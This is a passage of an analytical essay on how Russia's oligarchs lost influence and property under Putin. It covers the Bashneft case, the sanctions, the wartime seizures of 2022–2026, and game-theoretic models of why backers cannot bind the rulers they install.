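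This suggests that Putin's rules worked fairly well for billionaires who followed them, but Treisman's method has large gaps. He counts only people whose fortunes fell below $1 billion, so he misses anyone who lost two thirds of a larger fortune but remained a billionaire. The Forbes list leaves out officials and hidden wealth. It also doesn't capture some forms of pressure. Mikhail Gutseriyev left Russia in 2007 after officials pressed him to sell his oil company, Russneft, and came back in 2010. He later said that he had spent 20 percent of his time in Russia on business and 80 percent on confrontation.

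Many owners protected themselves by keeping money abroad. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) estimates that rich Russians' offshore wealth was about three times the country's official net foreign reserves, and roughly equal to all the financial assets households held inside Russia. From 2013 the government pressed companies to register in Russia again, and Deripaska's RusAl was among those that promised to do so.

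By 2015 Potanin was the richest man in Russia, with $15.4 billion, and Fridman was second, with $14.6 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses 23 Billionaires to Economic Crisis* (2015). Together the two, both of whom had backed Yeltsin in 1996, had more than OCCRP's 2017 estimate for Putin's entire inner circle. But they had much less political influence. Putin's entourage and United Russia officials took the top places in Forbes' 2018 ranking of Russians by influence, according to the online journal Russia.Post.

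### What influence remained

The old tycoons could still lobby for their own industries. Deripaska had also become a large car maker, and in the early 2000s his industry won prohibitive tariffs on older imported cars. Guriev and Rachinsky estimate that the tariffs let Russian manufacturers charge $2,000 to $4,000 more for cars priced between $4,000 and $8,000. The lobbying also helped keep Russia out of the World Trade Organization, although Putin had made membership a priority. So a tycoon could delay something Putin wanted if it concerned trade and the delay did not threaten Putin's power.

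Weiss (2013) argues in *Russia's Oligarchy, Alive and Well* that Putin spent much of his time refereeing disputes between new oligarchs such as Sechin and Timchenko. He compares Putin with the early tsars, whom the great noble families accepted because they needed a mediator. On this view, Putin was useful to the people around him only as long as he kept the balance among them.

The comparison with the noble families in Weiss's account explains a lot about daily politics in the Kremlin. Potanin and Deripaska fought over Norilsk Nickel from 2008 to 2012, in Russia and in foreign courts, and stopped only when Abramovich bought a stake to keep the peace. But the noble families had land and followers before there was a strong tsar. Timchenko, Rotenberg and Sechin rose through Putin, so disputes among them made each need his favour more.

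### Bashneft

Vladimir Yevtushenkov seemed to have followed every rule. His group, Sistema, owned the mobile operator MTS and had grown under the protection of Yury Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow. Between 2005 and 2009 Sistema bought control of Bashneft, an oil company in the republic of Bashkortostan, and according to Markus it coordinated every step with the Kremlin. When Luzhkov fell out with the Kremlin in 2010, Yevtushenkov abandoned him.

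In September 2014 investigators put Yevtushenkov under house arrest on a money-laundering charge. They claimed that the family of Murtaza Rakhimov, the republic's former leader, had acquired the Bashneft shares illegally and that Sistema had bought stolen property. A Moscow court ordered Sistema to hand its shares to the state without compensation. The privatisation was more than ten years old, but the court held that the prosecutors had acted in time, so the three-year limit introduced in 2005 did not protect him. The authorities released him in December, after the shares had changed hands, and later dropped the case. Treisman puts his fortune at $9 billion in 2014 and $2.8 billion in 2015. Because he remained a billionaire, Treisman's two cases of state pressure do not include him.

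The American Interest argued that Putin wanted to frighten rich Russians who were secretly giving money to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and to break the Rakhimov family's power in the region. There is no sign that Yevtushenkov had given Navalny anything. The Rakhimovs were also an unlikely target by 2014, since the Kremlin had replaced Murtaza Rakhimov in 2010 and his family had already sold the company. Markus cites reports that Sechin had planned the attack.

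Later events support Markus. In 2016 the government put a controlling stake in Bashneft up for sale, and several ministers said that a state company should not buy it. Rosneft bought it that October for about $5.3 billion. In November investigators arrested the economy minister, Alexei Ulyukayev, at Rosneft's headquarters, where Sechin had handed him a bag containing $2 million. Ulyukayev had at first opposed the sale to Rosneft. A court found that he had demanded the money as a bribe and sentenced him to eight years in prison, though he said that Sechin had set him up. In 2017 Rosneft sued Yevtushenkov's company, Sistema, for damaging Bashneft while Sistema owned it, and Sistema settled for 100 billion roubles, or about $1.7 billion.

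The Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, the association of big business, asked the Kremlin for leniency, as it had done for Khodorkovsky, and the Kremlin ignored it again. Unlike Khodorkovsky, Yevtushenkov had not financed opposition parties. After the Bashneft case, an owner who kept to the 2000 bargain still risked losing his company if someone closer to Putin wanted it.

### The sanctions of 2014

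In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, and the United States imposed sanctions on Timchenko, Kovalchuk and the brothers Arkady and Boris Rotenberg. Timchenko had sold his share of Gunvor the day before. That year the 21 richest Russians lost $61 billion, about a quarter of their wealth. The sanctions caused part of this loss, but much of it came from the fall in the oil price and the rouble.

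The business association kept silent about the annexation and the war in eastern Ukraine. Putin's friends competed to declare their loyalty. Timchenko told the news agency TASS that he would give everything to the state tomorrow if necessary. Kovalchuk was franker. In a remark recorded by the journalist Mikhail Zygar and quoted by Markus, he said that if he argued with Putin, he would lose some of his "access to the body", as Russians call personal contact with the ruler, and so punish himself more than the Europeans had. The warning to Putin about the economic cost of the policy came from Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister who owned no industrial empire.

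The men under sanctions tried to get their money back from the Russian budget instead. That autumn, soon after Italy seized four villas, an apartment and a hotel from Arkady Rotenberg, the Duma took up a bill to compensate Russians who lost property abroad. Many people were outraged that taxpayers might pay for a billionaire's villas, and the government and the Supreme Court rejected the bill. But in 2015 the government gave Rotenberg's company the contract to build a bridge to Crimea, worth more than 200 billion roubles.

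The Kremlin's foreign policy later hurt tycoons outside Putin's circle too. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned Deripaska, citing his statement that he did not separate himself from the Russian state, and RusAl lost half its market value on the next trading day. He gave up majority control of its parent, En+, to get the sanctions on RusAl lifted. In these years he often publicly criticized the central bank's high interest rates, but not the Kremlin's foreign policy.

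## War and the seizure of loyal owners' companies, 2022–2026

Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Later that day Putin met the country's leading businessmen in the Kremlin, told them that he had had no choice, and asked them to work with the government on the economic consequences. According to Marandici (2025), in *Russia's Oligarchs and the War on Ukraine*, the tycoons had no part in the decision to invade, and some apparently stayed away from the meeting to avoid Western sanctions. Most of those who attended were later sanctioned, according to *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

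The war cost the oligarchs a lot of money at first. Marandici added up the Forbes estimates for the 15 richest Russians of 2025. Their combined wealth fell 42 percent, from $271 billion in 2021 to $158 billion in 2022, then rose to $263 billion by 2024. These totals overstate the oligarchs' recovery, because a list of the richest people in 2025 leaves out anyone who never recovered.

### The few who objected

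In 2022, 11 of these 15 people, or their companies, expressed some regret about the invasion. Fridman, who grew up in Ukraine, called the war "a tragedy both for Ukrainians and Russians". Deripaska went further and called it an insanity that would "make us ashamed before our descendants". Neither man blamed Putin personally. In December 2022 a court confiscated a hotel complex and marina in Sochi from one of Deripaska's companies, though nobody has shown that his remarks were the reason.

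Oleg Tinkov, the founder of an online bank, was the only billionaire who openly opposed the war early on. In April 2022 he condemned it on Instagram, and within days he sold his 35 percent stake in the bank to Potanin's holding company. He said officials had threatened to nationalise the bank unless it cut ties with him, and that he had received about 3 percent of what the shares were worth. The bank denied any threats. Tinkov, who was already living abroad, gave up his Russian citizenship.

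Most of the others who condemned the invasion, such as Arkady Volozh, the founder of the internet company Yandex, also lived abroad. Inside Russia, businessmen stopped expressing regret once the police began to detain anti-war protesters. Several oil executives died in unexplained circumstances in the same period, which frightened the rest whether or not the state was involved.

### Sanctions and the loss of exit

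Until 2022 a tycoon who feared the Russian state could move to London with part of his fortune, as Berezovsky had done. Sanctions made this much harder. By Marandici's figures, the European Union froze oligarchs' assets worth €21 billion, Britain £22.7 billion and Switzerland $8.3 billion. Most lawsuits that sanctioned owners brought in Western courts failed. Fridman, who had settled in London, was back in Moscow by autumn 2023.

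Prokopenko (2023), in *Putin Is Betting On a New Class of Asset Owners*, reports that a record $243 billion in capital still left Russia in 2022, including $47 billion moved by private individuals. She calls moving money abroad essentially the elite's only form of protest against the war. In her account the sanctions also made rich Russians resent the West and accept the Kremlin's message that only Russia could keep them safe.

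Sanctions probably explain less of the tycoons' silence than this suggests. Three of Marandici's 15 (Prokhorov, the oil magnate Leonid Fedun and the steel owner Vladimir Lisin) avoided American, British and EU sanctions, and they didn't turn against Putin either. Owners could move their families and bank deposits abroad, but the state could still seize assets they couldn't move, such as steel mills.

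Oligarchs who stayed in Russia also profited by buying the Russian businesses of departing Western companies, which had to sell them at half their value and give the state a tenth of the proceeds. Potanin bought the operations of the French bank Société Générale, and Leonid Mikhelson, the head of the gas producer Novatek, took over those of Shell and Total.

### Prigozhin, a client with an army

Unlike the other rich men who depended on Putin, Yevgeny Prigozhin had armed men of his own. He had served nine years in a Soviet prison, opened restaurants in St Petersburg where Putin entertained foreign leaders, and grown rich on state catering contracts. From 2014 he ran Wagner, a mercenary company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. In 2022 the state let him recruit convicts from Russian prisons, and in May 2023 Wagner captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut after months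 of heavy losses.

By then Prigozhin was publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, of withholding ammunition from his men. Marandici attributes the shortages to corruption in military procurement. In June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have taken Wagner away from Prigozhin. On the night of 23 June he sent his men into Russia. They occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way.

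Putin called the mutiny treason on television. Few soldiers resisted Prigozhin's column, but no general, governor or leading businessman joined it. Khodorkovsky supported the mutiny from exile but gave it no practical help. On the evening of 24 June, Prigozhin accepted an offer negotiated by Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, and his men turned back. Under the deal, Prigozhin would move to Belarus and prosecutors would drop the case against him.

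A few days later Putin said that the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Prigozhin had therefore tried to coerce Putin with an army that Putin's government funded. On 23 August, two months after the mutiny, his private plane crashed north of Moscow, killing him and the nine others on board. The Kremlin denied any involvement. Western officials suspected an explosion on board, and Putin later suggested that someone had set off a hand grenade, but no public investigation has established the cause.

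Prigozhin had much more leverage than any banker in 1996, because Putin needed his soldiers and could not easily disarm them. He still failed because nobody else with power joined him. After he sent his men back, his only protection was a promise.

Prokopenko thinks the mutiny showed that the regime could face a crisis, and that Putin could not count on the old elite if it did. She thinks he was giving companies to new owners so that they would defend the regime to protect their property. But the seizures had started before the mutiny. In January 2023, Putin and the prosecutor general, Igor Krasnov, had already discussed returning strategic companies to the state.

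### The legal grounds

Almost every seizure began with a lawsuit by the Prosecutor General's Office. NSP, a Moscow law firm, sorted the suits since the invasion by their legal basis, and The Moscow Times (2025) published its figures in July 2025:

| Ground | What prosecutors argue | Value (bn roubles) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic company under foreign control | The owner lives abroad or has a foreign residence permit | 1,539 | Domodedovo airport |
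| Corruption | The owner ran a business while holding public office | 1,070 | Makfa, a pasta maker |
| Ineffective management | The owner is running the company badly | 621.5 | Western stakes in gas projects |
| Faulty privatisation | The original sale broke the rules | 385.4 | Metafrax, a chemical producer |
| Extremism | The owner supports Ukraine | 181.8 | KDV, a snack maker (seized after this count) |

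Prosecutors used residence abroad, the tycoons' usual insurance, as grounds for seizing their companies. Foreign investors need the government's permission to control a strategic company, and prosecutors began to treat Russians who lived elsewhere as foreign investors. The economist Andrei Yakovlev, in an interview with Russia.Post, dates the approach to 2023, when courts took several chemical plants from owners who lived abroad. By June 2024, about half the seized businesses had owners living abroad, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). Dmitry Kamenshchik, the main owner of Domodedovo airport, had residence permits for Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and a court seized the airport in June 2025.

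Prosecutors had rarely challenged old privatisations before the war. The Kennan Institute, an American research centre, counts three such suits in 2020, three in 2021, six in 2022 and forty in 2023, which together named 180 companies. Business leaders raised the seizures with Putin in November 2023, and officials tried to "completely dispel" their fears, as The Moscow Times reported. In May 2026 the Duma passed a ten-year time limit for privatisation cases, after billionaires lobbied hard for it. A three-year limit they won in 2005 had not stopped the state from taking Bashneft from Yevtushenkov.

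The new limit does not cover corruption suits, which by then were the more dangerous kind. In 2024 the Constitutional Court had ruled that the ordinary ten-year limit did not protect property that officials had acquired corruptly. Members of parliament may not run businesses, so if one did, even through relatives or twenty years ago, prosecutors can claim the whole company as the proceeds of corruption. Putin's system had encouraged rich men to take such seats, because this gave the Kremlin influence in the regions and the businessmen a chance to lobby. Five of the 20 richest Russians have held or still hold political posts.

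The extremism suits are the least predictable. In October 2025 a Moscow court declared that Denis Shtengelov, the owner of KDV, and his father, a Ukrainian citizen, were an extremist organisation. Prosecutors claimed that the father had financed Ukrainian military units. The state took 58 companies worth 497 billion roubles, nearly three times the total for all extremism cases NSP had counted by July.

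Owners have almost no chance in court. Fakeoff's *Who Will Own Russia After War*, an anonymous and openly hostile survey, claims that owners win fewer than 1 percent of their cases, and that the judges in the Makfa case reviewed 150 volumes of evidence in three days. In September 2025 Krasnov, who as Prosecutor General had greatly widened the grounds for seizure, became head of the Supreme Court, which hears the final appeals.

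Owners also could not keep their companies by offering the state money. Makfa's owners offered 10 billion roubles immediately and another billion a year for war-related charities if they could keep part of the company. Prosecutors valued the group at 46 billion. The state refused the offer and seized the whole group in May 2024.

### Konstantin Strukov

Strukov controlled Yuzhuralzoloto, one of Russia's largest gold producers. He had been a United Russia member of the Chelyabinsk regional parliament for more than twenty years, and Putin had given him a state honour in 2021. Britain had sanctioned him.

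Babel's *A major redistribution of property is underway in Russia*, a Ukrainian account, describes how the state took Konstantin Strukov's companies in nine days. On 2 July 2025 security officers searched his company's offices over alleged breaches of environmental and safety rules. Prosecutors then filed a corruption suit, claiming that he had run the business while he was a deputy and had registered assets in relatives' names. On 5 July he was on his private jet in Chelyabinsk, bound for Turkey, when officials cancelled the flight and bailiffs came on board to take his passport. He denied trying to flee. On 11 July a court awarded the state his other companies and 67.2 percent of Yuzhuralzoloto.

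Selling it took much longer. Two auctions failed in May 2026, the second of them a Dutch auction, in which the seller lowers the price until someone bids. A company belonging to Ruslan Baysarov, a businessman close to the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, eventually bought the package for 93.2 billion roubles, or $1.27 billion. The starting price had been 162 billion:

(162 − 93.2) ÷ 162 = 42 percent

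This resembles the discounts of loans for shares, but in 1995 the organisers excluded rival bidders, whereas in 2026 the state wanted more bidders and could not find them. High interest rates were one reason. Another was probably the seizure of the company from its previous owner, since a buyer without powerful friends could expect the same.

### Vadim Moshkovich

Moshkovich founded Rusagro, one of Russia's largest producers of pork and sugar, and represented the Belgorod region in the upper house of parliament from 2006 to 2014. He attended the Kremlin meeting on the day of the invasion and never opposed the war, though he sometimes criticised farm policy. Early in 2025 Rusagro moved its registration from Cyprus to Russia, as the government had long demanded of Russian companies.

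On 26 March 2025 officers arrested Moshkovich on suspicion of fraud. The case concerned a 2018 deal with another food company, and investigators later added a charge of bribery. He denies both. Some of his acquaintances asked Putin to help, and Putin declined to get involved, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. In 2026 prosecutors also filed a corruption suit over his years as a senator, and in May a Moscow court transferred to the state a 68 percent stake in Rusagro held by him, his relatives and a former director. Within days an affiliate of the state farm bank Rosselkhozbank was managing the shares.

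Babel puts the value of that stake at 67 billion roubles (about $890 million). According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, the Interior Ministry announced in June that the state had received assets of his worth 550 billion roubles (almost $7.6 billion). That sum covers everything investigators had frozen in the criminal case, including the shares. Even so, it is hard to see how the rest of his property could be worth seven times his stake in the company that made him rich.

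Elisabeth Schimpfössl, who studies rich Russians, told Babel that Moshkovich did not seem likely to cause the Kremlin problems. She thinks the company itself was the reason, because food production had become too important in wartime to leave to a private owner, however loyal. Bloomberg's report suggests another explanation, that he was less close to Putin than most men of his wealth.

### Why the totals disagree

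Officials, lawyers and foreign governments have published very different totals, often without saying what they cover:

| Trillion roubles | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | NSP | Corruption suits only, in 2025 |
| 2.5 | Prosecutor General Alexander Gutsan, 15 April 2026 | Assets returned to the state in 2025 |
| 3.1 | Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, January 2026 | All forcibly seized property in 2025 |
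| Over 4 | Gutsan, 19 March 2026 | Everything transferred through prosecutors' suits in 2025, including 50,000 pieces of real estate and 120,000 hectares of land |
| Over 3 | Gutsan, September 2026 | Corruption suits in 2025 and the first half of 2026 |

The first and third figures are consistent. Bloomberg notes that NSP's 1.1 trillion was about a third of all confiscations in 2025, which implies a total of a little over 3 trillion. The Ukrainian service is a party to the war, but its *In russia, the Scale of Nationalization in 2025 Broke All Records* (2026) is consistent with the Moscow lawyers' figure.

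Gutsan's own two figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Interfax's *Прокуроры в 2025 г. добились возвращения государству имущества на 4 трлн рублей* gives 4 trillion rubles, while TASS's *Russia recovers 32 oil, gas, transport infrastructure enterprises in 2025*, published less than a month later, gives 2.5 trillion. The 4 trillion is more likely to include land and buildings that the 2.5 trillion leaves out than to be a running total since 2022, as some outlets treat it. Krasnov had announced 2.4 trillion in March 2025 without giving a period, according to Reuters' *Russian state has claimed assets worth $28.7 billion, prosecutor says* (2025). If both his figure and the 4 trillion were running totals, 2025 would have added only about 1.6 trillion, much less than the 2.5 trillion Gutsan reported in April.

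His September figure, from Ведомости's *В России за полтора года изъяли имущество коррупционеров на 3 трлн рублей* (2026), also covers much more than companies, since it includes the homes and cars of minor officials.

Estimates of the value of assets seized during the whole war range from 4.3 to 6.5 trillion roubles, and the Ukrainian service published both figures within three weeks of each other. Part of the difficulty is valuing the assets. According to Fakeoff, NSP's count for the war left out 16 assets that presidential decrees had placed under temporary state management and whose value its lawyers could not determine.

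The totals depend heavily on a few valuations. Prosecutors valued Domodedovo at about a trillion roubles in their suits, roughly a third of the 3.1 trillion total for 2025. In January 2026 the state sold it for 66.1 billion, about half its asking price. Valuing Domodedovo at the asking price would cut the 2025 total to about 2.2 trillion.

The number of companies seized is also uncertain. 24 часа's *Русия национализира 805 компании чрез съдебни дела* reports that Vadim Yakovenko, the head of the state property agency, said in March 2026 that courts had handed over about 805 companies, but he was speaking from memory and gave no period. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart later attributed all 805 to 2025, which is almost certainly wrong. Novaya Gazeta Europe had counted 411 for the first three years of the war. One lawsuit can cover dozens of legal entities, as the KDV case did, so a count of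 companies overstates the number of owners affected.

AK&M, a Moscow agency that tracks mergers and acquisitions, added seizures to ordinary sales when it totaled the value of business deals. Seizures made up 7 percent of that total in 2024, over 20 percent in 2025 and about 40 percent in 2026, according to Mint's *Why is Russia seizing private businesses to bankroll its war in Ukraine?*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In the first half of 2026 the share was 42.2 percent, or $10.16 billion.

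Rusagro was by far the largest item. AK&M's total for five farming businesses was $9.5 billion, so it probably used something close to the Interior Ministry's $7.6 billion for Moshkovich's assets. With Babel's value for the Rusagro shares instead, the calculation becomes:

- Seizures: $10.16 billion − $7.6 billion + $0.89 billion = $3.45 billion
- All deals: $24.1 billion − $7.6 billion + $0.89 billion = $17.4 billion
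- Share: about 20 percent

On this reading seizures were still a fifth of the market, but the doubling between 2025 and 2026 comes from one disputed valuation.

### Who received the companies

Seized companies are supposed to go to the highest bidder at an open auction. Arnold Khachaturov, who heads CEDAR, an independent research centre, told The Wall Street Journal that more than 90 percent had ended up with state corporations or people with long-standing ties to Putin.

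Arkady Rotenberg, Putin's old judo partner, is the best-known beneficiary. A source close to the government told the Financial Times that he and his brother employed lawyers, economists and data analysts to find vulnerable companies and prepare the argument for prosecutors (The Moscow Times, *Rotenberg Brothers Behind Russia's Wartime Asset Seizures*, 2025). The claim comes from one anonymous source, but the pattern of ownership supports it. At least three seized companies went to the chemical group Roskhim. Russian journalists have linked Roskhim to Rotenberg, though his press service said in 2023 that it was not his. Novaya Gazeta Europe counted at least 11 large seized companies that passed to organisations close to him, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Domodedovo airport went to its competitor Sheremetyevo, in which he also has an interest.

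Ten more companies on that list got directors linked to Dmitry Patrushev, a deputy prime minister whose father used to run the FSB. Rosselkhozbank, which the younger Patrushev once headed, took Makfa. The state bank VTB received the farming group Pokrovsky. Umar Kremlev, a boxing official, received the car dealer Rolf, whose founder Sergei Petrov had criticised the government and moved to Austria. Relatives and associates of Kadyrov received the Russian business of the French dairy company Danone and several smaller firms.

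Yakovlev calls this "loans-for-shares 2.0" because the new owners would lose everything if the regime fell, as the lenders of 1995 would have if Yeltsin had lost the 1996 election. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) estimated in March 2025 that the state had already seized assets worth four times as much as the twelve companies in the original scheme, after adjusting for inflation. The bankers of 1995 brought Yeltsin something he lacked, such as cash or a television channel, but most of the new owners bring little beyond their closeness to Putin, and officials could replace any of them.

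### Sales, donations and the war budget

The seizures have raised surprisingly little money. The budget received 84.2 billion roubles from privatisation in 2025, mostly from seized companies, according to KM.RU's *Власти раскрыли крупнейшие приватизации 2025 года* (2026). Even against Gutsan's lower figure for that year, this is small:

84.2 billion ÷ 2.5 trillion = 3.4 percent

Sales of seized companies rose in 2026 with those of Domodedovo airport and the gold miner Yuzhuralzoloto. In November Kommersant reported that the federal property agency expected about 600 billion roubles for the year, but that sum includes dividends from state companies, which exceeded 500 billion in 2025. The government plans to spend 17.15 trillion roubles on defence in 2027. If the seizures are mainly a way to pay for the war, it is unclear why so little of the proceeds reaches the treasury.

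The state raised more from frightened businessmen than from its auctions. At a closed meeting with Putin in March 2026, Suleiman Kerimov, a senator whose family once controlled Russia's biggest gold miner, offered to give the budget 100 billion roubles, according to people familiar with the matter. Kerimov is exposed to the kind of suit that ruined Strukov, because he has sat in the upper house for nearly 18 years. Bloomberg later reported that the budget received $3.04 billion in "voluntary contributions" after the meeting. At that summer's exchange rate this was about 220 billion roubles, more than twice what privatisation brought in during all of 2025.

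In August 2026 Putin signed a decree that lets the government take temporary control of refineries, telecommunications networks, factories and transport facilities whose owners fail to protect them from Ukrainian drones. According to Russian government data cited in TVN24's *Kreml szuka pieniędzy. Na celowniku rosyjscy oligarchowie*, the state had not used the decree against any company by late November, but it could apply to at least 167 private facilities. No owner can guarantee that every drone will be stopped, so the decree lets the state seize a facility regardless of how its owner has behaved.

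### The men it has not reached

The very richest have mostly kept their companies. CEDAR found that seizures, attempted seizures or forced sales had affected 30 of the 311 people who had appeared on the Russian Forbes list, according to Fakeoff. Abramovich, Kerimov and the fertiliser magnate Andrei Guryev all held political office, and none has faced an investigation. Potanin, Mikhelson and Lisin still have their main businesses. Bloomberg's explanation is that most owners who lost their companies had weaker connections to the Kremlin.

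Closeness to Putin has not reliably protected business owners. Ilya Traber, a St Petersburg businessman, had known him since the 1990s and attended at least two of his birthday parties. In June 2026 officers arrested Traber over the murder of a former partner. During his 72 days in custody he gave up four strategic companies and his stake in a planned deep-sea port on the Baltic, a project worth an estimated 348 billion roubles. Investigators released him at the end of August and closed the case four days later, after concluding that he was not involved.

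It is unclear how many of these cases Putin decides himself. Yakovlev told The Wall Street Journal that "the pie is shrinking" and that the groups closest to the Kremlin were trying to take what was left. A sanctioned businessman told the Financial Times that Putin had lost all interest in the domestic economy and cared only about the war. Both descriptions fit Putin's refusal to help Moshkovich. If they are right, owners now have to fear any rival with better access to prosecutors, and Putin, the only person who could stop those rivals, usually does not intervene.

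## Why the backers could not control the man they backed

In 1996, wealthy businessmen gave Boris Yeltsin, who was ill and unpopular, the television coverage he needed to stay in office. By 2026, the state was taking companies from businessmen who had never opposed Putin, and no group of owners could make him stop. Economists have modeled how rich backers lose their hold on a ruler, and two of these models explain much of what happened in between. Both start from the fact that where courts are weak, nobody can make a ruler keep a deal.

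### Promises without an enforcer

A commitment problem exists when nobody believes a promise because nothing can force the person who made it to keep it once he is strong enough to break it. The problem also hurts would-be rulers, who would find more patrons if they could credibly promise them safety. Putin did keep his promise of immunity to Yeltsin, but Yeltsin had retired and owned nothing that anyone in the new government wanted, whereas the tycoons owned oil companies.

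*The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey by Egorov and Sonin (2026), summarises how Myerson (2008), in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains supporters' distrust of a new leader. A leader's lieutenants cannot be sure that he will reward them for past support unless he agrees beforehand to limit his own authority. He therefore accepts restrictions, and they support him only as long as he observes them. Even an autocrat may want a council that can turn against him, because otherwise few people would take risks for him.

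Such restrictions work only if the supporters find out when the leader cheats one of them and then respond together. Similarly, in Gehlbach and Keefer's theory of ruling parties, as Egorov and Sonin describe it, when the leadership seizes a party member's property, the other members hear about it and have a reason to protect him. Russia's tycoons always heard about such seizures, but they had no organisation strong enough to respond. The closest they came to a joint response was the letter that seventeen of them signed in support of Gusinsky in June 2000. *Centrifugal Forces* (2025), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, argues that the Kremlin later deprived them of independent organisations that could have helped them cooperate, and made the business associations dependent on the regime.

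The 2000 bargain therefore lasted only as long as it suited Putin, as Yevtushenkov found when the state wanted Bashneft.

### A weak ruler or a strong one

Tycoons who know that a ruler may turn on them can try to pick one who is too weak to do so. *Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin 2007; journal version 2009) models when this makes sense, using two oligarchs and a ruler whom they appoint. In each period, an oligarch either runs his business or tries to take the other's property by bribing judges and officials, which economists call rent-seeking and Russians call raiding.

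Guriev and Sonin use algebra, but a few made-up numbers that fit their assumptions make the argument easier to follow. Each cell gives the first oligarch's income:

| | The other produces | The other raids |
|---|---|---|
| **He produces** | 10 | 2 |
| **He raids** | 14 | 6 |

Each of two oligarchs earns more by raiding than by producing, whatever the other does. So both raid and get 6 each, although they would get 10 each if both produced. They need someone to stop them, and a ruler can do so at a cost to himself of, say, 2.

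The oligarchs can appoint a weak ruler, who has no popular support of his own and whom either of them can overthrow, or a strong one with a popular following, whom they can remove only together. The moves in each period are:

1. If the last ruler has fallen, the oligarchs jointly choose a new one, weak or strong, and each pays a cost for the change.
2. The ruler and the oligarchs bargain over whether he will protect property and how much each oligarch will pay him. Sometimes the ruler can dictate the terms, and sometimes one of the oligarchs can.
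3. If enough oligarchs reject the terms (one for a weak ruler, both for a strong one), the ruler falls and nobody's property is safe.
4. Each oligarch decides separately whether to produce or raid, and whether to overthrow a weak ruler.
5. A ruler who survives carries out the deal and collects his payments. The deal then expires.

The last step contains the commitment problem. The two sides can enforce a deal within one period, but not a promise about the next.

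A weak ruler cannot protect property, because either oligarch could overthrow him while the other is producing, then raid and earn 14. To stay in office, the ruler would have to leave each of them 14, or 28 in total, but together they produce only 20, and protection uses up 2 of that. If one oligarch proposes protection instead, he must leave his rival 14 and keeps 20 − 2 − 14 = 4, which is less than the 6 he gets when both raid. So the oligarchs keep raiding each other, and the ruler is too weak to rob either of them.

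A strong ruler needs the support of only one of the two oligarchs. He leaves that one with 6, as much as the oligarch would get if the ruler fell, and takes everything from the other. He still protects the two from each other, because he then keeps 18 − 6 = 12, compared with 12 − 6 = 6 without protection.

For each oligarch the strong ruler is a gamble. When the ruler dictates the terms, an oligarch has an even chance of getting 6 or nothing, which is 3 on average. When one of the oligarchs dictates them, he takes the whole 18 and leaves the other nothing, which is 9 on average. If the ruler has the upper hand 60 percent of the time, an oligarch can expect:

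(0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 9) = 5.4

That is less than the 6 an oligarch gets under a weak ruler, so the oligarchs choose the weak one. They do so even though the three men together would have 18 under a strong ruler and 12 under a weak one. Ignoring the cost of changing rulers, they would choose the strong ruler in this example only if he had the upper hand less than half the time.

A strong ruler is also harder to replace than a weak one. Oligarchs who regret choosing a weak ruler can replace him with a strong one. To remove a strong ruler, each needs the other's help, but as soon as one moves against him, the other does better by selling the ruler his loyalty. Guriev and Sonin conclude that in an unstable economy, where nobody knows what kind of ruler will suit them in a few years, oligarchs should prefer a weak one even if a strong one would be better on average.

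The model predicts that a strong ruler ruins some oligarchs and rewards others, which fits the different fates of Khodorkovsky and Abramovich.

The model is less accurate about protection. Under Putin the tycoons kept fighting each other for property, and Russians living in Russia sued each other in London. Markus takes this as a sign that they did not trust Putin to referee their disputes. Some owners may not have wanted a referee. Markus cites a 2007 survey of executives at 396 Russian manufacturers, in which 24 percent agreed that poor protection of property was an opportunity for business growth as well as a threat.

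### Did the tycoons think Putin was weak?

Guriev and Sonin believe that most oligarchs wanted a strong ruler in 1999. By then, they argue, the oligarchs had finished squeezing out the state and outside shareholders, and high prices for raw materials made secure ownership worth more to them than further raiding. So the oligarchs backed Putin "on a law-and-order platform" and found out too late that he no longer needed them.

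No tycoon is quoted as saying this, and the claim only loosely fits the events of 1999. Gusinsky backed Putin's opponents, and nobody has established that Potanin or Khodorkovsky paid for Putin's rise. The oil price was only starting to recover when Yeltsin named Putin his successor in August.

The behaviour of the Family, who had the most say, is better evidence, though it is mixed. In May Yeltsin dismissed the popular Primakov, who was strong in Guriev and Sonin's sense, and in August he settled on a man with no following, which suggests a preference for a weak ruler. In between, however, the Family reportedly offered its support to Luzhkov, who was far from weak. The Family probably cared most about personal loyalty and took Putin's lack of a following as additional reassurance.

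If so, the oligarchs were right about Putin's weakness for only a few months. The model fixes a ruler's strength when the oligarchs appoint him, but Putin became strong afterwards, through the war in Chechnya and the support of Berezovsky's television channel, ORT. In a short extension of the model, Guriev and Sonin let a ruler's popularity grow with the economy, and note that he may also work to entrench himself, as company managers do against their shareholders. They expect oligarchs who foresee this to be even more wary of a strong candidate.

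Berezovsky used his television channel, ORT, to help make Putin popular. A backer can stop giving money, but he cannot simply take back the voters his channel has won for someone else. He can only attack the president he promoted, as ORT did after the submarine Kursk sank, and by then Putin could take control of the channel.

A tycoon might also have knowingly accepted a strong ruler. Guriev and Sonin extend the model to more than two oligarchs. If any two of them can remove the ruler, he can safely ruin only one. For an owner of one of the 22 big business groups of 2003, the chance of being ruined would be 1 in 22, or less than 5 percent. Many businessmen would take this risk for the sake of order. But if it takes 12 of the 22 to remove the ruler, he can ruin 11 of them, and the chance rises to one in two. A tycoon who misjudged the ruler's strength would therefore also badly misjudge his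 own chance of survival.

### Why three can share power and two cannot

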